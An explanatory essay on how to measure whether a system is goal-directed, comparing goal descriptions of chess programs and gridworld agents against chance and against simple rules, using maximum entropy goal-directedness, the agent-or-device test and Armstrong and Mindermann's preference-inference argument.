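A prediction requires a description of some length, time to work it out, and certain knowledge about the system. Dennett accepts that predictions from physics are more reliable than those from design, which are in turn more reliable than those from goals. But he adds that the more reliable methods are harder to carry over to other systems and usually take too much computation to be practical. The table compares predictions in chess by length, time, and knowledge required.

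| Method | Length of the description | Time per prediction | Knowledge of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing by hand | All the code and network settings | Years for one second of Stockfish's search | Position, version, settings, thinking time, any random numbers |
| Running a copy | All the code and network settings | About as long as the program takes | Position, version, settings, thinking time, any random numbers |
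| "It wants to win", applied exactly | A few words and the rules of chess | Too long for anyone to finish, except near the end of a game | Position and earlier moves |
| "It wants to win", applied by a chess player | A few words and the rules of chess | Seconds | Position, earlier moves, rough strength |
| "Capture whenever you can" | A few words and the rules of chess | Seconds | Position |

"It wants to win" is a short description, but together with the rules of chess it determines which moves are best in every position. Anyone using it to predict a move still has to search for those moves, through as many as 10^120 games from the opening position by Shannon's estimate.

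In practice nobody does the work in full. A chess player relies on skill that took years to acquire and isn't counted in the length of the goal description. Dennett cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that experts can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Someone who has just learned the rules could read the same goal description and have almost no idea which move to expect.

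A predictor who isn't good at chess can get some help from another chess program. A search of a few plies would be enough for a rough shortlist of moves, but a deeper search takes far longer, so a predictor with little time has to accept more errors.

### A goal can be rewritten as a rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three cases that seem to support using length to tell which systems deserve a goal description. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat can be described either way, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as long as "keep the room close to the set temperature". The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play at a high level without any search. A rule description of the network consists mostly of a huge list of arbitrary-looking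 numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes only a few words.

But a rule description need not be a list. It can be any program that takes a position and returns a move, including a planner. Suppose we write a general planner that takes the rules of a game and a goal, searches the possible continuations, and returns the action that best serves the goal. If we build in the rules of chess and the values 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, the resulting program maps positions to moves, so it counts as a rule description. It makes exactly the same predictions as the goal description, and someone could run it without mentioning a goal.

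Orseau and colleagues call the general part an interpreter. If it takes c bits to write, then for every goal

length of the rule description ≤ length of the goal description + c.

The number c is the same for every goal and doesn't grow with the number of games. If c is 2,000 bits, then over 1,000 games like the one above, either description would save about 101,000 bits compared with chance, and their lengths would differ by at most 2,000 bits. Even that difference depends on the language. In a programming language with a built-in planner, c might be only a few bits, though the chess program would be the same. The conversion also works in reverse, because "it wants to do whatever this rule specifies" turns any rule into a goal and adds little to the description's length.

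Orseau and colleagues want to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They describe an agent by what it optimises and a device by how its outputs depend on its inputs. One version of their method gives a device description of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, however long the description takes to run. The interpreter limits how much worse a device description of an agent can do than an agent description.

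They also consider the speed prior, a weighting by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that penalises slow programs as well as long ones. Roughly, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. A planner that had to go through 10^120 games would have a time penalty of about 400 bits. With 30 moves at every turn, looking one ply further ahead adds about 4.9 bits. Unlike c, which is fixed, the penalty for rewriting a goal as a rule therefore grows with how far ahead the goal requires the planner to look. The capture rule, which uses only the current position, has almost no time penalty.

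Orseau and colleagues point out that counting running time creates a new problem. Their method doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so the penalty for running time would apply only to devices. If any device can be restated as an agent, almost everything may look like an agent, because restating it avoids the penalty. They suggest compensating by penalizing goals more heavily, for example by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. "It wants to win" would then count as 142 bits instead of 71. The factor of two doesn't follow from their argument.

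Someone choosing a method of prediction could count planning time against both descriptions, since a person who uses the goal also has to find the best move. The goal and the planner then score nearly the same again, as they should, because they are the same calculation. Counting time still separates both from quick rules that don't plan, such as "capture whenever you can". The main alternatives to a goal description of a chess program are therefore quick rules like that one.

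### Martians, and people with a copy

Anyone can download Stockfish and run a copy to predict its next move. If the copy reproduces every move, correcting its forecasts takes 0 bits per move, compared with 2.37 for the goal description in the example. It isn't obvious why someone with a copy would need to say that the program wants to win.

The philosopher Robert Nozick put a more extreme version of this problem to Dennett. Suppose Martians arrive who are as far beyond us as a clever engineer is beyond a thermostat. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict days ahead what the paper tape will show for the Dow Jones average, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting or believing anything. If beliefs are only a convenience for slower minds, then from the Martians' point of view we have none.

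Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers as he dials. But countless other finger movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Similarly, someone who doesn't realise that many different devices could serve as spark plugs doesn't understand a car engine.

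Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the car slowing down to avoid a collision. To the Martian, the human's success looks like magic. Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against a human must already treat that human as having beliefs and a wish to win. He thinks this supports his view, because intelligent beings can't avoid describing themselves and each other in this way.

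A person with a copy of Stockfish has much less information than the Martians do. The copy doesn't include the opponent, so the person can't use it to work out how next week's game against a club player will go. They could run it against many imitation club players and count the wins, but that would give only a general forecast of the result, which a spectator can make without a copy. But for a single move in a known position, the copy predicts better than the goal description, which adds nothing to the copy's forecast.

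The description is more useful for predicting many programs than for predicting one. In the trap from the three-ply example, ten engines that search every line to at least four plies will all decline the queen, whatever language they are written in and however they store the board. Someone who predicts by running a copy of each engine needs ten copies, and an eleventh for the next engine. Someone who knows only that an engine wants to win and sees four plies ahead can make the same prediction before its code is released. They can also expect the prediction to hold if programmers rewrite the move lister or change the processor, but not if they cut the search depth to three plies.

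Even with a single engine, running a copy shows its move in only one position at a time. After 1,000 runs, you have 1,000 moves and still need a description of what they have in common. Dennett's reply doesn't guarantee that this description will refer to a goal. Many different programs may share an Elo rating or a habit of capturing whenever they can, and Martians who overlooked these similarities would be missing patterns too.

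## Scoring a goal against chance and against a list of rules

Anyone who claims that a program wants to win should be able to say how much better that goal predicts the program's actions than random guessing would, and whether a short rule would predict them just as well. Computer scientists have developed a procedure for each comparison. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) compares a stated goal with the chance baseline, which is the forecast that every available action is equally likely. The agent-or-device test compares a list of goals with a list of rules. Both use log-probabilities, as we did for the shortlists, but with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

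### A goal with adjustable competence

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing it pursues that goal. The paper states the goal as a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, such as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

On its own, a utility function predicts only perfect play. It gives every inferior move a probability of zero, so the predictor loses infinitely many bits if the system makes one. With the shortlists, we avoided this by assuming a confidence such as 90 percent. MEG instead uses a family of policies, one for each level of success the system could reach. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the system's action in each situation.

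Suppose we want the member of the family that averages 0.75 points per game. Many policies have that average, including some that play well only with their knights. MEG picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose moves are hardest to predict. This follows the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle that a forecast should assume nothing beyond what we have stated. We have stated only a goal and a level of success, so a special skill with knights would be an extra assumption.

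For a single decision, the policies in this family all have the same form. If E[U | d] is the expected utility of action d, the policy chooses d with probability

π_β(d) = exp(β · E[U | d]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′]),

where the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β is the rationality parameter. The table shows what it does in a made-up position with four legal moves, which lead on average to 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 points.

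| β | 0.9 move | 0.8 move | 0.5 move | 0.1 move | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2% | 3% | 11% | 84% | 0.18 |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 57% | 34% | 8% | 1% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% | Almost 0 | 0.89 |

At β = 0 the policy moves at random, regardless of the goal. As β rises, it plays the best move more often. At β = 5 it still makes mistakes, but small ones much more often than large ones. A negative β describes a system that tries to lose.

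To score a system, we find the β whose policy best predicts what the system does and subtract the chance baseline. If the system follows policy π and has n_t actions available at step t, then

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π_β(d_t) − ln(1/n_t) ) ].

E_π is the average over what the system itself does, and the sum covers all its decisions. Apart from the search for the best β, this is the calculation that gave 101 bits for a shortlist over 40 moves.

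### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best predictor in the family does the same, which requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69. Its average log-probability is

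0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Predicting by coin toss gives an average log-probability of ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, the average log-probability is 0, and MEG is 0.69 nats, or one bit. The less reliable mouse succeeds four times as often as it fails, but its score is only a little more than a quarter of the maximum.

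The algorithm finds β by trial and error. It starts with some value of β, works out the policy for that value, and compares that policy's average utility with the system's. It raises β if the system does better and lowers β if the system does worse. The mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If β starts at 0 and the algorithm adds the whole difference each time, β goes to 0.60, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.69. The algorithm can't get stuck at a wrong value, because predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies.

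When the system makes a series of decisions, the algorithm also has to work out how each action affects later ones. It uses soft value iteration, a method by the computer scientist Brian Ziebart that works backwards from the last decision, much as minimax does. Minimax carries back the score of the best move. Soft value iteration carries back

(1/β) ln Σ exp(β × value of each next action),

which is close to the value of the best action when β is large and depends more on the other actions when β is small.

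### What a score of zero means

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change a system's MEG, because the best β halves. Earlier methods lacked this property. If we fix β at 1, the average log-probability for the perfect mouse is −0.13 when cheese is worth 1 and −0.018 when it is worth 2, though the mouse does the same thing in both cases.

Reversing the utilities doesn't change the score either. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also gets 0.19, because β = −0.69 predicts its behavior equally well. A program that always finds the quickest way to lose could therefore have a very high MEG for "it wants to win". MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than random. Without that correction, a tester should at least check that β is positive.

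MEG is never negative, and it can't exceed the sum of ln n_t over all the decisions. For a decision with 30 legal moves, the limit is 3.4 nats. With one legal move, the limit is zero, so a forced king move adds nothing to MEG, even though any goal would predict it. MEG is also zero if the system can't affect the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that this zero is ambiguous. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese, where it scores zero whatever it does. Zero is also the highest possible score there, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. The same happens in a chess position where every legal move loses. Reporting the maximum possible score alongside the actual one helps, since 0 out of 0 means the test was uninformative, while 0 out of 3.4 means the goal failed to predict anything.

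### Worse players and easier goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. It gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind also pushes it up one square, so moving along the row next to the cliff is dangerous.

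Each policy received two scores. The first used the actual rewards as the utility function. The second used a small neural network to search for the utility function over the squares that gave the highest MEG, as someone might do if they didn't know the goal.

In the first experiment, the agents chose a share ε of their actions at random and otherwise followed the best policy. These are some of the results, in nats.

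| ε | Actual rewards | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

As expected, both scores fall almost to zero as the agent becomes more random, although the score for the actual rewards rises slightly at the end. That score is surprisingly low even at ε = 0.1, when the agent takes a random action only a tenth of the time. It is 2.4, so the rewards predict a typical run only about 11 times as well as chance does. In the second experiment, the optimal policy for the one-square goal scored 37.8.

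The likely reason is that the policies MEG uses for its predictions rarely make very harmful errors, whereas an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour. In the position with four moves, suppose a program plays the best move nine times in ten and otherwise picks any of the four at random. Its MEG is 0.73 nats out of a possible 1.39. A forecast with the right error rate that treated all mistakes as equally likely would improve on chance by 1.04 nats. A tester who is wrong about which mistakes to expect, the question Stich raised, can therefore give a correct goal too low a score.

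The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three or four. The agent followed an optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | Actual rewards | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score in CliffWorld generally falls as the goal grows, though it rises from three squares to four. In chess, if 15 of 30 legal moves win and a program picks one of the 15 at random, "it wants to win" predicts its move better than chance by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If only one move wins and the program finds it, the improvement is ln 30, or 3.4 nats.

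The second column stays high because the optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the actual rewards do. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to tell a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. MEG gives a partial answer, because the more specific goal scores higher if the system's behaviour fits it. But the other goal squares in CliffWorld would give the agent the same reward and are just further away, so the higher score doesn't show that the agent is indifferent to them.

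The first row also shows that the search can miss the highest score. The network should be able to represent the actual rewards, or something close to them, so the highest score can't be much below 37.8. The search found only 34.3. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe its result as a lower bound.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves a theorem about distant goals. If a system's decisions affect the final result only through some earlier state, then its MEG for that state is at least as high as its MEG for the result, provided that we allow any utility function over the state. In chess, the first 20 moves affect the result only through the position and game record they lead to. If those moves are goal-directed towards winning, they must therefore be at least as goal-directed towards some kind of position at move 20. A tester can therefore find evidence of a goal before the game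 ends, but a high score at move 20 doesn't show whether the program wants to win or simply wants positions of that kind.

### Testing goals against rules

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with rules instead of with chance. Their test is meant to turn judgements like those about the stone, the thermostat and AlphaGo into probabilities.

It begins with a list of rule descriptions, each with a starting weight, and the weights add up to 1. For each rule, we calculate the probability it gives to everything the system did, and multiply by the weight. The sum of these products is the probability of the record under the rule mixture, M_rules. We do the same with a list of goals to get M_goals. If we think at the start that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device, then Bayes' rule gives

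P(agent | record) = M_goals / (M_goals + M_rules).

The weights prevent a long list from winning just because it is long. A list of a trillion rules will probably contain one that fits the record by luck, but if the weights are equal, that rule starts with only a trillionth of the total weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A rule can use only two facts, the triangle's last move and what is in the cell ahead. The cell ahead can be empty or contain a wall or one of the four balloons, which, combined with the four possible last moves, gives 24 situations. A rule picks one of four moves in each situation, so there are 4^24 rules, or about 280 trillion. There are only four goals, one for each balloon. An agent takes a best move except when it makes an error, and the test averages over all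 possible error rates.

Suppose the triangle moves right ten times through empty cells, straight towards the magenta balloon, and right is the only best move each time. We can work out both mixtures step by step:

- Under the goal mixture, magenta starts with a weight of ¼. Since we don't know the error rate, the first correct move has probability 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on up to 10/11. These multiply to 1/11, so the total is 1/44, or 0.023.
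- Under the rule mixture, the triangle is in the same situation every time. At first each of the four moves has probability 1/4. After one move to the right, another has probability 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13. These multiply to 0.0035.

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.0035), or about 0.87. This calculation leaves out the small contribution of the other three goals and the fact that the first step has no previous move.

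The result depends on the route. Suppose the triangle moves right five times along a corridor, meets a wall, and moves up five times towards the balloon. The goal mixture still gives 0.023, because every move is the best one. But the rule mixture now has to cover three different situations, and its probability falls to 1/56 × 1/4 × 1/35, or 0.00013, so the probability of "agent" rises to 0.994.

The probability that the system is an agent also depends on the lists and the starting odds. With 40 possible balloons instead of four, naming the right one would take a factor of 1/40, and ten straight steps would give 0.39 instead of 0.87. With four balloons but a starting belief that only one system in ten is an agent, the result would be 0.42. Reporting only "87 percent likely to be an agent" leaves out the lists and starting odds behind that number.

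### Circles, walls and random moves

The table shows how well the two mixtures predicted six of the triangle's journeys. The figures are negative log-probabilities in nats, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Rules | Goals | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Rules |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Goals |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Goals |
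| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Rules |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Goals |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Rules, narrowly |

On the trip to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.9 nats makes "agent" about 940 times as likely as "device". The trip to the blue balloon gives higher odds, about 100,000 to 1, although the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, so even an inefficient route there is strong evidence of a goal.

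For the journey with the switch, agents could change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without that allowance, the goals would have scored 92.1 and done worse than the rules. A similar allowance could help with a chess program that plays for a win until its position gets worse and then plays for a draw. For the test to be fair, the tester has to add the allowance before looking at the results.

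The triangle that turns at walls might seem to want to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues say this impression fades once we know the simple rule, to turn when there is a wall ahead. But "avoid walls" wasn't one of their four goals, so the test shows only that the rules scored better than the goal of reaching a balloon, not that they would score better than every goal.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that tests for telling agents from non-agents assume well-defined classes of each. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects how well a formal model fits a system. Both procedures have this limit, but they are still useful to someone who wants to know whether "it wants to win" predicts a program better than "capture whenever you can", because that person has already chosen the two descriptions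 to compare.

In the last row of the table, the test gives a 92 percent probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, but both mixtures do worse than chance. The chance baseline for 100 steps with four possible moves is 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, and the rules miss it by slightly less than the goals do. For the run in circles, the baseline is 34.7 nats, and the rules do far better than chance while the goals do worse. The agent-or-device test only compares its two candidates with each other, so a tester also needs the chance baseline to find out whether the more probable one beats chance.

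### Why beating chance is not enough

The opposite mistake is to check a goal only against chance. In the example of ten straight steps, chance gives the record a probability of about one in a million. The goal mixture gives it a probability about 24,000 times higher, a saving of 14.5 bits, and the rule mixture about 3,700 times higher, a saving of 11.8 bits. Most of the goal mixture's saving comes from the triangle's regular movement, which a rule captures too, so someone who compared the goal only with chance might mistake it for the whole explanation.

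We can compare "it wants to win" with the capture rule in the three chess positions from earlier. Suppose the program mates on f2, recaptures with the queen on d4, and castles in the quiet position. For each description, we assign 90 percent of the probability to the moves it predicts and divide the rest equally among the others. In the quiet position, "it wants to win" predicts the five moves an experienced player would name.

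| Position | Legal moves | Bits saved by "it wants to win" | Bits saved by the capture rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate on f2 | 43 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| Recapture on d4 | 35 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Quiet position | 33 | 2.57 | −3.23 |
| Total | | 11.82 | 6.02 |

Against chance, the goal scores highest in the recapture position and lowest in the quiet one. But its entire 5.8-bit lead over the capture rule comes from the quiet position. A tester who used only tactical positions like the first two could collect thousands of bits in favour of "it wants to win" without any evidence that it was a better explanation than the capture rule.

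The rival description can also be a statement of what the system was made to do, instead of a rule about particular inputs. *Making the "stance" explicit* discusses base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its author feels that saying a base model "wants" to minimise its prediction error adds nothing to a description of what the model was made to do. Suppose the model has 50,000 tokens to choose from and the text so far is "The capital of France is". A forecast that gives "Paris" a probability of 90 percent scores about 15 bits better than chance if the model produces that token. But "it wants low prediction error" and "its developers trained it to predict text" both lead to that forecast, so the 15 bits don't favour the goal. The author does find it very useful to treat base models as having beliefs, so the beliefs in a goal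 description can be worth keeping even if the goal isn't.

### A ratio between two ways of making policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a third score, which doesn't require anyone to name the goal. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. One picks an action at random for every situation. The other picks a random reward function and then finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. The score is

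G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

A policy that is optimal for many reward functions gets a high score. In a stricter version, only a few situations have rewards, so a good policy has to plan ahead.

We can't calculate these probabilities directly except in tiny examples, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on policies of both kinds. If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier assigns a new policy probability p of coming from random rewards, the score is p / (1 − p). For example, p = 0.8 gives a score of 4.

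In environments with 10 states and four actions, the most useful clue for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies made from rewards did so less often. Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a simple simulation in which a cab picks up and delivers passengers, and the classifier again learned to tell the two kinds of policy apart. But when they altered trained policies so that each action that stayed put had a 50 percent chance of being replaced by one that moved, the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. It may have learned to detect movement rather than the pursuit of a goal, and Xu and Rivera call the Taxi results inconclusive.

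This ratio is another comparison with chance because its denominator uses random actions. Xu and Rivera say that random policies only roughly approximate the rule mixture of Orseau and colleagues. Most random policies follow no short rule, so a policy can score highly against them and still be easy to describe with a short rule.

They also describe a measure by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy that does compare a goal with short rules. For each possible goal, Kosoy takes the length of the shortest program that achieves it at least as well as the system does, and subtracts the length of the goal. The system's score is the largest difference across all goals. If "capture whenever you can" won as many games as the chess program, the shortest program that won that often would be very short, and "it wants to win" would get a low score. But a general planner with the goal written into it also counts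 as a program, so for a finite game like chess, the score can't be much more than the length of the planner. This is the interpreter problem again. Computing the score also requires searching all possible goals and programs, which nobody can do in full.

### Running the comparisons on a real program

To calculate MEG, a tester has to be able to run other policies in the system's environment. A record of what the system did isn't enough, because the tester also needs to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. This is easy to find out in chess, where anyone can play out another move, but much harder for a program that trades shares or deals with customers.

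The other main obstacle is the amount of computation required. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, but CliffWorld has only 40 squares, and they warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems. Soft value iteration is certainly intractable for the whole of chess, since it would have to work backwards from the end of every possible game. The agent-or-device test has the same difficulty, because it requires finding the best actions for each goal before counting how often the system takes them.

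For chess, a tester can use a strong engine to estimate the expected score of every legal move in a position, then fit β to the program's choices. The engine has to be stronger than the program. If it looks only three plies ahead, like the three-ply program that takes the queen and gets mated, it will rate the capture as the best move, and the tester will count the blunder as evidence for "it wants to win." A stronger engine gives the capture a low expected score, which lowers the fitted β.

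The expected scores also depend on the opponent, since a trap may be the best move against a beginner but a poor one against a grandmaster. MEG treats everything outside the system as an environment with fixed probabilities, so the tester has to specify the opponent. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this stops working when the opponent adapts. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation needed to solve such games by standard methods grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. In chess, the tester can avoid this by using one fixed program as the opponent, but the score then applies only to games against that program.

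Small samples can also inflate the score. MacDermott and colleagues say that a tester who doesn't know the system's policy can average over recorded runs instead, and they call this estimate unbiased. That is correct if β is fixed beforehand, but not if the tester chooses β to fit the same runs. Suppose we watch the mouse make a single choice. If it goes to the cheese, an infinite β predicts this perfectly, and if it goes the other way, a β of minus infinity does. The estimate is 0.69 either way, even if the mouse decided by tossing a coin. The tester can avoid this by fitting β on one set of positions and calculating the score on another. The capture rule's confidence must be fitted and scored the same way, or the comparison will favour whichever description has more room to adjust.

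Even a careful score holds only for the variables and conditions that the tester chose.

Some later methods need less computation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a task with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1, even if the agent is weak. This replaces the family of policies with a few performance figures, but the tester has to measure the agent's abilities separately, and a score above 1 means the tester underestimated them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) estimates an agent's policy in small grids from how often it takes each action, and compares it with the optimal policy. This avoids fitting β but still requires a task simple enough that someone knows the best moves. Both scores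 compare an agent with random or ideal performance, so a tester still has to run the capture rule, or whatever the obvious shortcut is, on the same task.

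## Ruling out goals that would fit any behaviour

A goal can fit every move a program made and still be worthless. In Shannon's short game, White picked legal moves at random and played g3, d3, Bd2 and Nc3. Suppose someone claims afterwards that White had a goal all along, and writes it as a utility function:

U(game) = 1 if White's moves are g3, d3, Bd2, Nc3, and 0 otherwise.

White achieved this goal perfectly. Anyone can construct a perfectly achieved goal for any record of behaviour, because some utility function always ranks what happened above everything else, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses an argument by the researcher Rohin Shah, who applies this even to a creature that only twitches.

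White had 20, 21, 28 and 29 legal moves on its four turns, so random play produces this sequence once in 341,040 games. Knowing the utility function in advance would have saved a predictor 18.4 bits compared with chance. But nobody could have written it in advance, and specifying one sequence out of 341,040 also takes 18.4 bits, so the goal only restates the recorded moves and saves no bits overall. It also predicts with certainty that White will open its next game with 1. g3, but a random player opens with that move one time in twenty.

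"It wants to play whatever it plays" will never be wrong, because it doesn't rule out any move. We could also give every outcome a utility of zero, which makes every move a best move. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) notes that this zero function fits any system whose outputs we treat as decisions, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The paper concludes that we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. But anyone predicting moves already has a reason to require that a goal improve their forecasts. The zero function doesn't, because it gives every move the same probability as the chance baseline.

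### Scoring results instead of moves

MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways to exclude goals that merely copy the behaviour. They use the one that scores the outcomes of actions, not the actions themselves. In chess, we can restrict the utility functions to those over wins, draws and losses. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change MEG, so unless wins and losses have equal utility, we can fix a win at 1 and a loss at 0. The only number left to choose is the utility of a draw, which isn't enough to encode a list of moves.

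This restriction matters most for programs that always play the same move in the same position. If we allow any utility function over moves, every such program gets the maximum score, even one that chose its move for each position at random when it was installed.

Defining goals over results instead of moves helps only if the results are coarse. Every legal move leads to a different position, so a utility function over the positions immediately after the move can single out any move, just as a function over moves can. A language model's action is the text it writes, and MacDermott and colleagues say we would learn little from measuring its goal-directedness towards that text.

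Recording only wins, draws and losses can also hide a real goal. A program that tries above all to keep its queen on the board might win, draw and lose about as often as a random player. It would then score close to zero for every goal about results, and a tester who didn't consider goals about the queen would conclude that it had no goal. Results alone will also look inconsistent if someone tells a program before each game whether to play for a win or a draw, so the tester has to let the utility function depend on that instruction.

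### Charging for long goals

The other remedy is to subtract the length of a goal from the bits it saves, as we did with "it wants to win". If a program makes 40 random moves, with 30 legal options each time, a goal that simply lists those moves saves 196 bits but takes 196 bits to write, so the net saving is zero.

A penalty for length doesn't rule out short goals about moves. "It wants to capture whenever it can" is only a few characters longer than "It captures whenever it can" and makes the same predictions. The goal doesn't fit every behaviour, because the program could decline a capture, but the word "wants" adds nothing to the rule. A tester who penalises length still has to compare the goal with the plain rule.

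If we penalise only the length of the goal, someone could also keep the short goal "to win" and explain every bad move with a long account of the program's errors. We could penalise the length of that account too, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that even this isn't enough to identify the goal.

### Five accounts of one blunder

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that watches a person, works out what the person wants and then helps. They split behaviour into a goal R and a planner p, which turns the goal into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

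The argument is easiest to follow with the three-ply program that captures the queen and gets checkmated. Let π be its complete policy. Every pair in the table produces π.

| Goal | Planner | Was taking the queen a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Searches three plies and counts material | Yes |
| None, since every outcome scores 0 | Follows π whatever the goal is | No |
| 1 for each move that π selects, 0 for any other | Takes the move that scores highest at once | No, and the program never makes one |
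| −1 for each move that π selects, 0 for any other | Takes the move that scores lowest at once | Yes, like every other move it plays |
| To lose | Reverses the goal, then searches three plies and counts material | No, its good moves are the mistakes |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs that mention π degenerate. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not remove them. Running the planner on the goal gives us π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair consists of that program and a few extra instructions. If the program takes 5,000 bits and the instructions take at most 50, every degenerate pair is within 50 bits of the minimum. Length also hardly separates "to win" from "to lose", because the pair with "to lose" needs only two more reversals.

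Any of the five will do for predicting the program, but someone who wants to help it needs to know which is right. They would extend its search if it wanted to win, leave it alone if it wanted nothing, and help it lose if it wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, there is some goal for which it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible helper could.

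They prove that the degenerate pairs are short, but only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer. Their reasons come from human psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person would have to give the size of every such bias.

The conjecture is probably false for the three-ply program. The shortest description of its moves is very likely the sensible pair, a three-ply search with a material count. The degenerate pairs then contain the sensible pair plus some extra instructions, so "to win" is the simpler explanation. But it is simpler by only a few bits, and a different programming language could reverse the order.

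Another reply is that the argument would also count against physics. We could describe the history of the world with laws that do nothing and a starting state that lists every later event, yet simplicity still seems to help physicists find laws. But a physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have little left to ask. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict what a person would do in any situation and still doesn't know which of the person's actions were mistakes.

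Counting running time doesn't rule out these pairs. The pair with no goal runs as fast as π. The planner that looks for the highest-scoring move can run π just once if it recognises this kind of goal and plays π's answer. Without that shortcut, it would have to run π once for each of perhaps 30 legal moves, which would add a penalty of about 4.9 bits under the speed prior. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally long doesn't help either, because we could use the pair with no goal when the program has White and the pair that rewards obedience to π when it has Black.

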